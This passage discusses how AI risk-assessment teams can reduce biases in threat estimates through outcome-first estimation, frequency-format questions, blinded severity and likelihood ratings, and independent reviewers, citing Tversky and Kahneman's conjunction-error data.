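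Requiring a causal pathway removes threats that nobody can explain, but it can make the remaining ones seem more likely. The Istanbul forecasters gave higher estimates to an outcome when it came with a cause, and every scenario that passes a pathway test includes a cause. A team can limit this effect by estimating the probability of the general outcome, such as any AI-assisted attack that blacks out a region, before anyone reads a detailed scenario.

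The wording of a question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman tried four versions of their heart attack question on different groups of students:

| What the question asked for | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, including the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 11% |

An AI team could likewise ask how many of 1,000 groups that attempted an attack would obtain the material, and how many of those would then make a working weapon. Asking this kind of question takes little effort and has better experimental support than most remedies. It makes related estimates more consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

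Rating severity and likelihood separately might stop a frightening death toll from influencing the likelihood estimates. One group would estimate the harm, and another would judge the chance of each step without seeing the toll. A virologist can estimate how often a beginner would succeed in growing a virus without knowing what happens later in the scenario. The second group can't be completely blinded, since everyone knows a pandemic would be terrible, but a team could at least rewrite all its scenarios in the same plain format and at the same length.

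Outside reviewers help only if they don't share the team's blind spots. The mechanics in the fault-tree study knew cars well and still overlooked the missing branches. Reviewers should therefore come from different fields and write down their own threats before they see the company's list. They should do this before they meet, because Sunstein cites research in which discussing a remote risk made people more worried, even when most of what they heard was reassuring. A team could test its reviewers the same way the study did, by giving them a list with several known threats removed. If they don't notice the gaps, their approval of the full list is little evidence that it is complete.
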